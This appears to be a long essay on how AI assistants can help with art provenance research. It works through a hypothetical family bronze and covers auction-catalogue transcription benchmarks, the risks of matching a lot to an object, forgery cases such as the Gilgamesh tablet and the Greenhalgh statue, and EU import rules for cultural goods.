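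The AI Provenance Assistant at Santa Clara University, in California, translates a question into a database search, adding related terms and alternative spellings of names, and then explains why the results match. The team copied records of about 30,000 artworks that had passed through the Jeu de Paume in Paris, the museum that the Nazis used as a depot for looted art. When asked how many works went to Nazi leaders, the tool gave a total of 208, of which 81 went to Hitler. Michigan Public's *An AI chatbot is joining the search for art* (2026) reports that a question about the Jewish banker Hugo Simon brought up more than 70 works from his collection.

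The Santa Clara team has not yet written up the tool for publication, so its accuracy is hard to judge. Carla Shapreau, who teaches cultural property law at Berkeley, thinks the tool shows promise but wants such tools to link to scans of the original files, because the summaries in online databases can contain mistakes. "It's all speculative if you can't look at the evidence," she told Michigan Public. The Leeds prototype already links to the scanned catalogues.

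Even the original files can be misleading. Michael Santoro, one of the Santa Clara developers, says in Smithsonian magazine's *To Recover Artworks Looted by the Nazis, Researchers Are Getting Creative* that the information in such databases may be incomplete or flawed, "sometimes on purpose". If a tool of this kind had searched the archives that Drewe altered, it would have quoted his forgeries accurately and linked to them.

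Marc Masurovsky, co-founder of the Holocaust Art Restitution Project, objects that many archives remain undigitised and privacy laws restrict others, so no AI tool can search them.

### Looking for the 1968 sale

Masurovsky's objection would apply to the owner of the bronze. The Jeu de Paume records cover the wrong objects, and the German auction records used at Leeds are several decades too early. Heidelberg University Library has a large online collection of sale catalogues from 1901 to 1945, which *Lot Machine* (2026), a paper on extracting lots from catalogues by computer, lists among its references. A London catalogue from 1968 falls outside those dates and may well survive only on paper.

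An assistant can still help. It should first ask whether the page shows the name of the auction house, a date or a sale number, since otherwise the owner would have to consider every London saleroom that sold Asian art that year. It can then suggest where to check the sale:

- **The auction house's archive**, or that of a firm that later took it over. It may have a marked copy of the catalogue with prices and the names of buyer and seller, though the house may refuse to disclose names.
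- **The National Art Library** and other libraries that collect sale catalogues. A complete copy would supply the title page and any photograph of the lot.
- **A printed list of prices**, if the house issued one after the sale. It might show whether lot 112 sold.
- **Newspapers and art-trade magazines** from the weeks around the sale. They are a long shot for a small bronze.

A model can give all of this from memory with little risk, because none of it implies that a particular document exists. A shelf mark does, so the assistant should take it from the library's own catalogue or leave it out.

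A tool from a quite different field offers a good model for what the assistant should report when its search finds nothing. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a system for exploring the internal documents of tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical companies. The system confines the language model to documents the researcher has selected and labels any claim that draws on the model's background knowledge. A script without a language model checks each quotation against the source text.

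INDRA's instructions also require the model to report negative findings by noting which documents contain no evidence for a claim. If a user asks who Rosa Parks is and the selected documents do not identify her, the model answers that it cannot tell from them, although it could identify her without them. The developers' tests of the whole system are preliminary, but an ordinary assistant could start reporting negative findings now.

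For the example file, a good report might read:

> I searched the National Art Library's online catalogue for London sales of Asian art in 1968 and found no entry matching your page. The library may hold catalogues that it has not listed online. The auction house would have to search its own archive. Nothing found so far shows who sold or bought lot 112.

The detail matters because "nothing found" can mean several things. The assistant may have searched a collection that could never have held the record, or may not have searched at all. It can also miss records in the right collection. The Leeds prototype missed roughly one expected record in seven on specific questions. American Ancestors mentions a record in which transcription software had rendered "Harvard College" as "Harman Collens", so a search for Harvard would not have found it. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the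 sale did not take place, and it is no evidence of where the bronze was in 1968.

### When this help is low risk

Naming archives and kinds of record that might help is low risk, whether or not the AI has a search tool. For example, knowing that the National Art Library collects sale catalogues would hardly help someone launder an object's history.

Citing a specific record is low risk only if the assistant has retrieved the record or its catalogue entry and gives the user a way to open it. The link should lead to a scan of the original document if one exists. The assistant should also state what it searched and what it could not search, so that the owner does not take a missing database entry as evidence of a gap in the bronze's history.

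This may be too strict about memory when the source is a well-known published catalogue. Nearly nine in ten of the references from the best model in Naser's test were real, and even a half-remembered reference can be a useful lead, so a clear label saying that the assistant has not checked it is probably enough. A unique archival record needs more caution because the model is less likely to have seen it, an archivist will have to spend time looking for it, and the label will probably disappear when the owner copies the reference into a letter.

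The last condition is that the owner should add nothing to the ownership history until somebody has read the document. Even the complete 1968 catalogue might not show whether lot 112 was the family's bronze.

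## Reading auction records and matching a lot to an object

The owner of the bronze has one page of the 1968 catalogue and may ask an AI assistant to read it. The proposed rule counts this as low-risk help. But the owner probably wants to know both what the page contains and whether lot 112 is their bronze.

Transcription here means copying out what is on the page, including expanding abbreviations and sorting the entry into fields such as lot number and height. Matching means deciding that a lot and an object are the same thing. Anyone with the page can check a transcription, but confirming a match takes other evidence, because whoever wrote the entry in 1968 had no reason to distinguish that bronze from others of the same height.

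Changing one word in an ownership history can turn a transcription into a match. "A bronze figure of a deity was lot 112 in a London sale in 1968" transcribes the auction record. Replacing "A" with "The" claims that the lot was the family's figure, which would then meet the 1970 threshold.

### Transcribing a catalogue page

*Lot Machine* (Zinnen, Mund and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI models transcribe old auction catalogues. The catalogue pages come from Heidelberg's online collection of more than 15,500 catalogues. Researchers can search the text by keyword, but the collection has no separate record for each lot. The aim was to have a model turn a page image into a list of lots, with each lot's number, maker, title, date, dimensions and description in separate fields.

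For the test, the team chose five German catalogues dated between 1908 and 1935 and prepared correct records for 1,378 lots on 152 pages. They scored each model on structural accuracy and character error rate. Structural accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model's fields and their contents match the correct record. The character error rate measures mistakes in the copied text, so 0.03 means about three wrong characters in every hundred.

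| Model | Structural accuracy | Character error rate | Structural accuracy, counting invented lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-OCR | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Gemini-Flash | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

At Mistral-OCR's error rate, the 34-character description of lot 112 would contain about one wrong character. An error in the word "deity" would hardly matter, but a misread lot number could lead the owner to ask the auction house about the wrong object.

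Mistral-OCR scored 0.99 on copying dimensions as printed, but 0.75 on splitting them into height and width, mainly because it often added "cm" to bare numbers. This is harmless in a German catalogue, but if a London catalogue gave heights in inches without repeating the unit, the model would record a bronze at less than half its actual height.

The page layout caused other problems. In a 1909 catalogue, an artist's name appears above a block of lots. Lot 22 is a heath landscape, and lot 23 has only ditto marks in place of a title. To identify lot 23 as another heath landscape by the same artist, a model has to take the title from the line above and the artist from the heading. The models transcribed ditto marks so inconsistently that the researchers added an instruction to replace the marks with the words they stood for. In another catalogue, Mistral-OCR copied Hans Baldung Grien's name from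 a heading into the text of the lot below.

The software also reads a catalogue one page at a time, so it can miss a heading on the previous page. The same problem arises for the owner of the bronze, who has only one page to show the assistant. An earlier heading might have named the seller or the region the bronzes came from.

Zinnen and colleagues acknowledge that a single annotator prepared the correct records for their test, so nobody knows how much a second person would have disagreed. The annotator also made the records by correcting Mistral-OCR's output, which may have favoured that model. The researchers therefore call its score of 0.87 an optimistic upper bound.

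The main scores also leave out lots that a model invented, for example by treating part of the page's layout as a separate object. The researchers argue that a simple program can remove most of these afterwards, since they often have no lot number. That is reasonable for a library with a programmer, but an owner who uploads a photograph of a page to a chatbot has no such program. The lower scores in the last column are probably a better guide to what the owner would get.

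However, the test left out the most expensive general-purpose models because of their cost and repeated timeouts. The researchers expect their figures to become outdated quickly, and a leading assistant may do much better on one cleanly printed page in English. I would not read the table as a measure of what the best current models can do.

The format of the records has two problems that more capable models would not fix. First, the format cannot express uncertainty. One catalogue lists a "Barockstuhl", a Baroque chair, and "Baroque" might be a date, a description of the style or part of the object's name. The annotator had to choose one, and the finished record does not show that they did. Second, the format has no field for a price, a seller or a buyer, although some of the catalogues have these in handwritten notes, so even a model with a perfect score would leave out the names that an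 ownership history needs.

Even so, the owner can find nearly all of these errors by comparing the transcription with the page, and the researchers recommend that people check the output.

### One chance in forty

Suppose the assistant transcribes the page perfectly. It could fairly describe the height of lot 112 as an excellent fit for the family's bronze.

Suppose that 40 surviving bronzes fit the description "a bronze figure of a deity, 9½ in.", that one of them is lot 112, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The chance that the family's figure is lot 112 is then 1 in 40, or 2.5%, even though it fits the description, because the other 39 fit equally well. Measuring the figure to the nearest millimetre would not help, because the cataloguer apparently rounded to the half-inch.

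Forty is an invented number, and the true number might be several hundred. The height alone would make a match likely only if the number were very small, since even with four candidates the chance would be 1 in 4.

A mismatch would be much more informative. If the family's figure were 15 cm high, it could not be lot 112 unless somebody had made a serious measuring error. A short description like this one can rule objects out but is poor evidence that a particular object is the one sold, which is easy to forget when the only bronze in front of you fits. An assistant can make the same mistake, because the conversation contains one bronze and one catalogue entry and doesn't mention the other 39 bronzes.

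The calculation also assumes that the page's presence among the family's papers is not evidence, which may be wrong. If the seller attached the page to the 1974 invoice, somebody who had handled the bronze thought, or at least claimed, that it was lot 112. That would deserve more weight than the height, although a seller has an obvious reason to want a pedigree. But if a relative went through old catalogues in the 1990s looking for a bronze of the right size, the page is in the file only because the height matches. An assistant should ask where the page came from before it comments on a match.

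Better search tools could make this problem worse. Imagine a database of 2,000 bronze deities from post-war London sales, 50 of them nine and a half inches high. A search for lots that fit the family's bronze would return all 50. The family's bronze may have been sold there once, twice or never, so nearly all of those lots must be other bronzes. The searchable records that Zinnen and colleagues hope to produce would be very useful to honest researchers, but they would also let anyone find a genuine old lot to match almost any ordinary object.

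### What would raise the odds

A photograph of lot 112 would help most. Old bronzes pick up distinctive damage, and a bent finger or a chip in the base could quickly rule out the other 39. The family's page has no photograph, but the complete catalogue may have one on a separate plate.

A sticker could also be very strong evidence. Suppose the owner turns the figure over and finds an old paper label with the number 112. Assume that the real lot 112 had an even chance of keeping its label, and that one in 500 of the other bronzes would have a label with the same number by coincidence, perhaps from a different sale. The calculation then goes like this:

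- The chance that a given bronze is lot 112 and still has its label is 1/40 × 1/2, or 0.0125.
- The chance that it is one of the others and has a "112" label anyway is 39/40 × 1/500, or about 0.002.
- The first chance is about 87% of the two added together.

So the label would raise the probability of a match from 2.5% to about 87%. These inputs are invented too, and a skeptic could reasonably choose less generous ones. But numbers are much less likely than heights to match by chance, so the label is much stronger evidence.

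Matching an object to an auction lot does not show that the object is ancient. National Museums Liverpool's *Sculpture (Forgery)* records a carved head with a printed label, number 213, still stuck to it. The collector Sir Henry Wellcome acquired the head at a Sotheby's sale in December 1906. The label may well come from that sale, although the record does not say so. The head is a forgery of an Egyptian antiquity, so even a perfect match to the 1906 catalogue would show only that the forgery had been made by then.

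The auctioneer's book might name the buyer of lot 112. If the buyer was the dealer who sold the grandfather a bronze in 1974, the match becomes much more likely. But the name would show only who bought the lot, not that it was the family's figure, and a dealer in South Asian art might have bought a dozen bronzes that year.

The bronze may also have gone unsold. An auction house prints its catalogue before the sale, so the page shows only that the house planned to offer lot 112. If the bidding was too low, the bronze may have gone back to its owner. Some provenance records, including the Rijksmuseum's data, can flag a lot as unsold. An unsold lot could still help the family with the 1970 threshold, because the bronze would have been in London in 1968 whether or not it sold. But it would not add a link to the ownership history, because the bronze would not have changed owners.

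### The tablet and the box of bronze fragments

A false ownership history can include a real sale, a real lot and even the right buyer. The false history of the Gilgamesh Dream Tablet seems to have included all three. The tablet is a piece of clay, about 6 by 5 inches, inscribed with part of the Epic of Gilgamesh, a poem from ancient Mesopotamia.

The US Department of Justice's *Amended Verified Complaint in Rem* (2021) gives the government's account of how the cuneiform tablet reached the United States. In 2003, an American antiquities dealer and a cuneiform expert bought it in London from the family of a Jordanian coin dealer. They posted it to the United States, apparently without the legally required customs entry. Dirt made the text unreadable until the expert cleaned the tablet.

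In 2007 the dealer agreed to sell the tablet for $50,000 without any provenance. When one of the two buyers came to collect it and asked for a provenance, the dealer wrote in a letter that the tablet had been part of lot 1503 at a 1981 Butterfield & Butterfield auction in San Francisco, and that a small museum was said to have disposed of it.

Butterfield & Butterfield did hold an auction in 1981, and the catalogue listed lot 1503 as a "box of miscellaneous ancient bronze fragments". That description does not match a clay tablet, but the letter described the lot as miscellaneous objects that the catalogue had not fully described. Claims about the contents of such a box are hard to disprove decades later.

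As The Art Newspaper notes, the date was useful because it fell years before the United States banned imports of cultural property from Iraq in 1990. It was too late to meet the 1970 threshold, but the story about a small museum hinted at an earlier arrival.

Later sellers made the history sound more certain. A catalogue from one of the 2007 buyers called the provenance "clean" and listed a single American owner for the previous 25 years. A rare-book dealer's catalogue then offered "a clear provenance". The next owner took the tablet to an auction house. The complaint does not name it, but Artnet News' *The Founders of Hobby Lobby Are Suing Christie's* identifies it as Christie's.

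According to the US Department of Justice, the original dealer told the head of the auction house's antiquities department in January 2014 that the tablet's provenance could not be verified and would not hold up in a public auction. The house arranged a private sale instead. That July, one of its employees wrote to the buyer's representatives that "we can safely say it left Iraq before 1981". Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, paid $1,674,000 for the tablet, which was meant for the Museum of the Bible in Washington.

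In 2017 the museum's staff reviewed the papers and could document nothing before 2005. The auction house sent them the 1981 catalogue and an invoice showing payment for several lots, including lot 1503. Someone had concealed the buyer's name on the copy. Prosecutors say the name was the antiquities dealer's.

If so, the dealer really had bought lot 1503. Anyone with access to the auctioneer's books would have found the right buyer, lot and date, and might have concluded that the letter was true. All the sale documents could be genuine without showing that the tablet was in the box.

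A collections director at the museum wrote that the tablet "is not a bronze fragment and could not be mistaken for one". The new head of antiquities at the auction house replied that vague descriptions were not unusual for objects of this type. That is correct, and it is a good reason not to rely on such descriptions to match a lot to an object.

Federal agents had seized the tablet in September 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Rare Cuneiform Tablet Bearing Portion of Epic of Gilgamesh Forfeited*, Hobby Lobby consented to the forfeiture because of the illegal imports in 2003 and 2014. The government's account of the letter and the telephone call therefore remains an allegation. The dealer denies confirming the history to the auction house, and Christie's told Artnet News that its investigation did not support any suggestion that it knew of the original fraud.

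### A statue made to fit the catalogue

According to detectives cited in a November 2007 Associated Press report, the Greenhalgh family of Bolton, in the north of England, had a genuine catalogue of the 1892 sale of the contents of Silverton Park, a country house in Devon. They searched it for ideas about what to fake, Shaun Greenhalgh made the objects, and the family then presented the catalogue as proof of provenance.

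Their biggest sale was the Amarna Princess, a 52 cm alabaster torso that supposedly showed a daughter of the pharaoh Akhenaten. Bolton Museum bought it in 2003 for £440,000. The seller claimed that a great-grandfather had bought it at the Silverton Park sale.

Bailey (2006), in *How the entire British art world was duped*, reports that three lots in the catalogue might have included the statue: a draped female figure, a group of five marble statuettes, and a group of eight Egyptian figures. None of these 14 objects was described well enough to identify. The British Museum nevertheless accepted the provenance and the statue. Bailey thinks that people gave the history too much importance and were relieved by it, because more than a century in Britain meant that nobody had recently smuggled the statue out of Egypt. The 1968 page could reassure the owner of the bronze in the same way.

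A report posted on the Ancient Egypt and Archaeology Web Site in December 2004, before the exposure, shows how much a sensible person can infer from a vague catalogue entry. The writer concedes that the catalogue has no recognisable description of the statue, but suggests that the princess stood in the long gallery at Silverton Park and that an earlier member of the family may have acquired it in Rome. The writer adds that nobody at the time would have recognised the subject, so people might have taken the torso for a classical figure. This account is plausible, and it explains away the missing description. An AI assistant could produce a similar one in seconds if a user asked why a catalogue did not mention their statue.

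The 1-in-40 calculation does not apply to a case like this because it assumes that the bronze was made without reference to the catalogue entry. A match is then at least weak evidence that the bronze is the lot described, but not if a forger used the entry to make it.

Few people could have consulted another copy of the catalogue. Looting Matters' *Antiques Rogue Show reaction* (2009) found only one listed on WorldCat, a shared catalogue of library holdings, and that copy was at the Getty Research Library. It would presumably have confirmed the sale without describing the statue any more clearly.

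The Greenhalghs used the same sale again for a supposedly Assyrian stone relief that reached the auctioneers Bonhams. According to Antiques Trade Gazette's *It was Bonhams and ATG columnist who first raised alarm*, Richard Falkiner, who advised Bonhams and wrote for the Gazette, thought the relief was an obvious fake. He and a colleague went to the British Museum, where they learned that the museum wanted to buy another relief from the family because it matched a nineteenth-century drawing in the museum's collection.

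The two visitors found this match suspicious because a book had reproduced the drawing in detail in 1991, and a forger could have worked from it. The museum looked again and found a mistake in the cuneiform and a modern harness on the horses. This account comes from the Gazette, which gives its own columnist much of the credit. According to other reports, the museum's experts were the first to have doubts.

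The drawing complicates the advice about photographs. A picture of lot 112 would be excellent evidence if it showed the same damage as the family's bronze, but weaker evidence if the figure first appeared after the picture was published, because the figure could then be a copy. In this case, the grandfather's invoice or the insurance list might help if it clearly described the figure.

A judge sentenced Shaun Greenhalgh to four years and eight months in prison.

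### Where the low-risk label fits

The rule rightly treats transcription as low risk. An assistant will make some mistakes, but the owner can correct them against the page. The assistant should keep "9½ in." as printed beside any conversion to centimetres, and point out anything it could not read or that may depend on a missing heading.

Matching a lot to an object should not come under the same label as reading the record. If an assistant tells the owner that lot 112 is the family's bronze, it adds a place, a date and perhaps a sale to the bronze's history. This is much like suggesting a previous holder, which the rule treats as risky. Yet an owner who asks for help reading an auction record could get this answer without either the owner or the assistant noticing that the task had changed.

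I don't think an assistant should refuse to discuss a match. Families trying to recover looted art often have to work out whether a lot in an old sale was their painting, and a careful comparison can help them. For the bronze, the assistant can explain that the material and height fit lot 112 but would also fit many other figures, and suggest that the owner look for a label under the base and ask a library for the complete catalogue.

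The AI should not put "London sale, 1968, lot 112" into the provenance text. Even adding "possibly" would probably mislead a museum, since few readers would take the word to mean one chance in forty. Unless better evidence turns up, the owner can show the museum the page separately and explain that nobody has established whether it describes this bronze.

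## Organising facts the user already has

Suppose the owner of the bronze types out what is in the four papers and asks an assistant for a timeline. The proposed rule treats this as low risk, but a careless assistant might produce this:

| Date | Event | New holder | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Purchase | Grandmother | London |
| 1968 | Auction sale, lot 112 | Unknown | London |
| 1974 | Purchase | Grandfather | London |
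| 2003 | Insurance | Family | – |

Each row comes from a real document, but the assistant has added a year and a buyer to the grandmother's note, assumed that lot 112 was the family's bronze and that it sold, and placed the grandfather's purchase in London without being told where it happened. A museum that received this table would conclude that the bronze easily passes the 1970 threshold.

The assistant split the papers into events, decided who did what, turned the dates into years and filled in the blank fields. It did not make up a collector or an archive reference, but each of these steps can lose any doubt expressed in the papers.

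### Splitting the text and naming the parties

Software that extracts data from museum provenance texts goes through the same steps more explicitly. Mariani and colleagues designed an annotation scheme for it, which is a set of labels that experts attach to parts of a text so that a model can learn to do the same. The software first uses the punctuation convention to split the text into events. Each event then gets up to four basic labels:

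- **party**, for the people or organisations involved;
- **method**, for how the object changed hands, such as "purchased" or "by inheritance";
- **location**;
- **time**.

Each party also has a role. A sender parts with the object, willingly or not, and a receiver obtains it, lawfully or not. An agent, such as an auction house, acts as a go-between.

Labels can overlap. One entry for a Cézanne landscape lists Marius de Zayas and "his wife Virginia Harrison" in New York "by c. 1930". The couple gets one party label, and each spouse also gets their own. The words "by c. 1930" get two labels, one for time and one for vagueness.

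In the grandmother's note, "bought" is the method, "London" is the location and "before the war" is a vague time. The note doesn't name a party, so the sender and receiver boxes should stay empty. The careless table lists the grandmother as the buyer, presumably because she wrote the note, but she may have been describing someone else's purchase.

Models can learn this labelling quite well. In *Vague, Incomplete, Subjective, and Uncertain Information in Digital History*, a dissertation that collects his work with Rother and Koss, Mariani (2026) reports tests on provenance texts from the Art Institute of Chicago. In 1,200 test texts, the first model marked 3,713 boundaries between events, of which 3,654 were correct, and missed 62. Long notes in square brackets caused many of the mistakes. Ignoring any boundary inside brackets cut the number of wrong boundaries from 59 to 23 and raised the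 F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy and coverage, from 0.98 to 0.99.

A second model labelled the parts of each event. About 95% of its labels were right, and it found 93% of those it should have found, for an F1 score of 0.94.

These texts were unusually easy, though. Museum staff had written them to a shared convention, whereas a family's papers follow none, and the researchers discarded 112 texts that had typos or departed from the convention. The 17 labels in the second test also included ones for vagueness and incompleteness, but apparently none for words such as "possibly" and "probably". The score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would keep those words, which matter most when an owner is unsure.

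### Four kinds of imperfection

Mariani divides the imperfections in provenance data into four kinds. The last column applies them to the bronze.

| Kind | Meaning | Typical wording | In the example file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | The event is certain, but its date or place is approximate | "circa 1945" | "before the war" |
| Incompleteness | Information is missing | "unknown owner" | No buyer in the note |
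| Subjectivity | The answer depends on how somebody interprets the sources, and interpretations may conflict | "1935 or 1937" | Which war the grandmother meant |
| Uncertainty | The event may not have happened | "possibly" | Whether this bronze was in the 1968 sale |

People often confuse vagueness with uncertainty. The date of the auction is known exactly, but it is unclear whether the family's bronze was there. An assistant might respond to that doubt by entering the auction as "c. 1968", which would wrongly suggest that the date is approximate.

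Vague dates are hard to record because most tables require a year. Mariani's main example is *Cagnes*, a 1910 painting by André Derain. According to its provenance text, a New York firm, Louis Lion & Co., had it "by Feb. 1957". The firm could have acquired the painting at any time between 1910 and 28 February 1957, a period that includes both world wars and the painting's move from Paris to New York. The easy entry for the date of purchase, 1957, may therefore be wrong.

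Mariani then narrows the range. A Getty reference list has the firm in business from 1949, so it presumably bought the painting no earlier than that. This is a good inference, and anyone can check it if the table keeps the original words and the reason for narrowing the range. For the grandmother's note, the table could similarly give September 1939 as the latest date, leave the earliest date blank, and add a comment that the latest date assumes she meant the Second World War.

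Doubt about one owner can also change the possible acquisition dates for the next. The provenance text for Manet's *Flowers in a Crystal Vase*, at the National Gallery of Art in Washington, lists Galerie Charpentier as a possible owner because, according to a note, the gallery exhibited the painting in 1951. If the gallery did own it, the next owner, Edward Molyneux, acquired it in 1951 or 1952. Otherwise, he could have acquired it at any time from 1938 to 1952, including during the war. Mariani's models do not extract anything from notes, so he wants a specialist to check such cases.

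Even specialists can mix up words that express confidence. One chapter of the dissertation describes "possibly" as more confident than "probably", the reverse of normal usage. An assistant should therefore copy the writer's word instead of replacing it with a supposed equivalent.

### Early trials with ChatGPT

The website Open Art Data's *Dialogue with ChatGPT about Nazi era provenance gaps* (2023) shows how an early chatbot handled doubt in an ownership record. The site asked about a Mondrian painting of trees, which the museum listed as belonging to its first owner, Willem Beffie, from "1912 until 1943?". ChatGPT reported that he owned it "until at least 1943", though it added that the date was uncertain. The words "at least" rule out an earlier date, which the museum's question mark had left possible.

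The site then told ChatGPT to ignore uncertain dates. ChatGPT now found a gap of 44 years between the painting's creation and the first certain owner, who had it "after 1956". But only 1943 had a question mark in Beffie's entry. ChatGPT had also ignored 1912, which was the evidence that Beffie was the first owner.

Later that month, Open Art Data asked ChatGPT to list the uncertain wording in the provenance of a Picasso at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. It caught the question marks, and also "and/or", which the site had told it to treat as uncertain. The provenance text has seven entries, but the table on the site has only five. The two missing entries cover three owners, who held the picture from 1937 to 1996. Neither entry contained uncertain wording, so the omission did not affect the answer, but anyone who reused the table as a timeline would have created a 59-year gap.

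In a December 2024 post filed under the Nelson-Atkins Museum, Open Art Data asked a newer model, GPT-4o, about gaps. These trials were all informal, and current assistants are much more capable. The errors are still worth checking for, because a reader who sees only the finished table would not notice them.

### Filling every box

A form encourages a model to fill in every field. *'Appears to be about'* (Wise, Fenlon and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 140 catalogue records that ChatGPT 4o made from the archive of 4-H, an American youth organisation. The records described documents and photographs, not ownership histories, but the task was similar because the model had to read an item and fill in fields such as creator, date and source. The researchers used casual prompts to find out what results a volunteer without AI training would get.

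About 70% of the fields were accurate. When ChatGPT entered "unknown", it was right an average of 81% of the time per record. But it entered "unknown" or left a field blank in only about one and a half of some 14 fields per record. One document contained only the words "4-H / For Youth / For America", and ChatGPT still produced a record with 15 fields, only four of them unknown.

Several of the other errors would be serious in an ownership history:

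- It took dates from file names, so that the date somebody scanned an old document became the date of the document.
- It sometimes listed everyone a document mentioned as a contributor to it.
- It invented plausible collections that an item might belong to, such as "National 4-H Conference records and publications". In a provenance table, the equivalent would be "private collection, London".

ChatGPT sometimes showed its reasoning, as when it entered "United States (assumed based on IRS reference)", which lets a reader see what the answer depends on. Wise and colleagues found that it more often gave guesses and inventions without warning.

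The study is limited because a single person assessed most of the records and OpenAI has released much stronger models since. The researchers also think better prompts would have helped, including explicit instructions about uncertainty. An owner with a shoebox of papers is unlikely to write such instructions, so the assistant would have to handle uncertainty well without them.

### Recording who decided

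The *Provenance Parser* of rijksmuseum-mcp+, an open tool for searching the Rijksmuseum's ownership histories, has split the histories of 48,539 artworks into 101,092 events. About a fifth of these events only refer the reader to the history of a companion work. Fixed rules settled about 97% of the events. The developers gave the remaining difficult cases to a language model, Claude Sonnet, which had to write down its reasoning.

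Each entry has a tag that shows whether a rule or the model decided it, so a researcher can find and check all the model's decisions. In one example, the text reads "with dealer [Name], to the museum". The model labelled the dealer as the sender because the "dealer is the intermediary selling to the museum". Under the scheme of Mariani and colleagues, an intermediary would be an agent. The dealer may have owned the work or handled it for somebody else, and a researcher can spot the problem only because the tool kept the model's reason.

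The tool also flags uncertain events, gaps, unsold lots and prices that cover several works, such as the 550,000 guilders the museum paid in 1908 for Vermeer's *Milkmaid* and 38 other paintings.

The *Milkmaid* also shows how fixed rules can lose information. Its history begins with a Delft couple, Pieter van Ruijven and Maria de Knuijt, followed by their daughter and then her widower, and the museum has put a question mark before each of these three entries. The first row of the developers' published excerpt lists only van Ruijven, because the rules drop the second of two co-owners, a limitation the developers acknowledge. The excerpt also omits the question marks. The tool can store them as a separate flag, but anyone who copied those rows into a report would present three doubtful owners as certain.

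No language model was involved in that error. The 97% measures the share of events the rules could handle, not the share they got right.

### The example file as a table

For the bronze, a better table keeps the wording of each source and states what kind of link it supports:

| Source | Exact wording | Kind of link to this bronze |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Grandmother's note, undated | "bought in London before the war" | Conjectured: the note has no object, buyer or year |
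| (b) Page from a London sale catalogue, 1968 | "a bronze figure of a deity, 9½ in." | Conjectured: many bronzes fit, and the page does not show that the lot sold |
| (c) Invoice to the grandfather, 1974 | Not yet copied; the owner reports a height of 22 cm | Documented for a 22 cm bronze, inferred for this 24 cm one |
| (d) Insurance list, 2003 | Not yet copied | None: at most, it shows that the family had the figure in 2003 |

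Each row represents a source rather than an event, because four events in date order would look like the history of one bronze when the papers may concern two or three.

The table also makes gaps easier to see. The owner has not copied out the invoice, which is the strongest paper in the file and may include the dealer's name or a better description. None of the papers records how the figure passed from the grandfather to the present owner. The owner probably knows, so the assistant can ask and add the answer as a fifth row, with "owner's account" as the source.

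The last column goes a little beyond organising, because somebody has to judge the evidence to fill it in. If the owner found the grandmother's note tied to the bronze, for instance, the link would be inferred rather than conjectured. The assistant should ask where the note was found before choosing a label. Leaving the column out would be simpler, but then the note and the invoice would look equally strong.

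### What the owner supplied

The rule refers to facts the user already has, but an assistant usually has only the user's report of them. Most owners would paraphrase the grandmother's note as something like "Grandma bought it in London before the war", because that is how the family has always told the story. This paraphrase leaves out the doubt in the note. An assistant could then enter the grandmother as the buyer and the bronze as the object, and its table would match what the owner wrote.

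Wise and colleagues found a similar problem in one record. ChatGPT had transcribed a document and then described it from the transcription. The description matched the transcription, but ChatGPT had made the transcription up, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. Likewise, checking an assistant's table against the owner's summary it was made from would not reveal errors in the summary.

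Asking for photographs of the papers would help with honest mistakes of this kind, though not with forgeries. An assistant therefore can't guarantee that the entries in its table are true, but it can record whether each one came from a photograph, the owner's typing or a family story.

Mariani proposes a more formal version of this for museums. Each event would be listed with who asserted it, the sources they used and how confident they were. If researchers later rejected an event, they would mark it "obsolete" and keep it on file. That is probably too elaborate for one family's bronze, but an assistant could add a column showing where each entry came from with almost no effort.

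The origin of each fact matters more when the owner reuses the table. If the owner saves the careless table and a month later asks a different assistant to tidy it up for a museum, "1939, purchase, grandmother, London" is now one of the facts the user already has. The second assistant has no reason to suspect that the year came from the first assistant, unless the table still includes the grandmother's words.

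## Drafting a chain of owners

The owner of the bronze now has a table of four sources and will probably ask the assistant to turn it into a paragraph, because a museum record or sale catalogue needs a provenance text. Under the proposed rule, doing so counts as risky. The obvious objection is that somebody has to write these paragraphs.

Museums have a duty to research and publish the ownership histories of their objects. Rother, Koss and Mariani (2026), in *Provenance as accountability*, trace this duty to a 1998 conference in Washington on Holocaust-era assets, which drew delegates from 44 countries. After the conference, this work became a normal part of what museums do. Auction houses and heirs also have to tell buyers something about an object's past.

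Good records also help to expose theft. In 2023 the British Museum dismissed a staff member over the loss of objects, which the BBC estimated to number 2,000. According to Rother and colleagues, the curator thought responsible first sold only uncatalogued pieces. He later sold some that the museum had published online, and a buyer who compared the records became suspicious. An assistant that refused to help write such records would mostly be turning away people with a good reason to ask.

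### What EU import law asks for

The law requires some owners to account for an object's past. Since 28 December 2020, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/880* (2019) has banned the entry of cultural goods illegally removed from the country where they were created or discovered. Since 28 June 2025, importers of certain older objects have also had to submit one of two documents through a central electronic system, according to Malta Customs' *New import controls on cultural goods effective 28th June 2025* (2025).

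| Object, if made or found outside the EU | Document | Evidence of lawful export |
|---|---|---|
| Archaeological objects and parts of dismembered monuments, more than 250 years old, whatever their value | Import licence, which a national authority grants or refuses | The importer uploads it with the application |
| Other listed goods, such as paintings, sculpture and manuscripts, more than 200 years old and worth €18,000 or more each | Importer statement, which the importer signs | The importer keeps it and shows it to customs on request |
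| Listed goods below these limits | Neither, though the ban still applies | Customs may ask for it if a shipment looks suspicious |

Suppose the owner lives in London and wants to sell the bronze in Paris. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers on the EU legislation* (2024) counts liturgical statues, even free-standing ones, as parts of dismembered monuments. A bronze deity made for a temple more than 250 years ago would therefore probably need a licence, whatever its value.

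A licence applicant must upload colour photographs and, if the country of origin required an export permit, a copy of the permit. The applicant also signs a declaration accepting responsibility for everything in the application and affirming due diligence. An importer statement needs no advance approval. The importer declares that the object left its country of origin lawfully and describes it well enough for customs to identify it. Kulturgutschutz Deutschland, a German website on the protection of cultural property, calls this procedure "self-certification".

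*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1079* (2021) lists other papers that can support either document, including invoices, insurance papers, wills, auction catalogues and sworn declarations. Officials decide how much weight to give each one.

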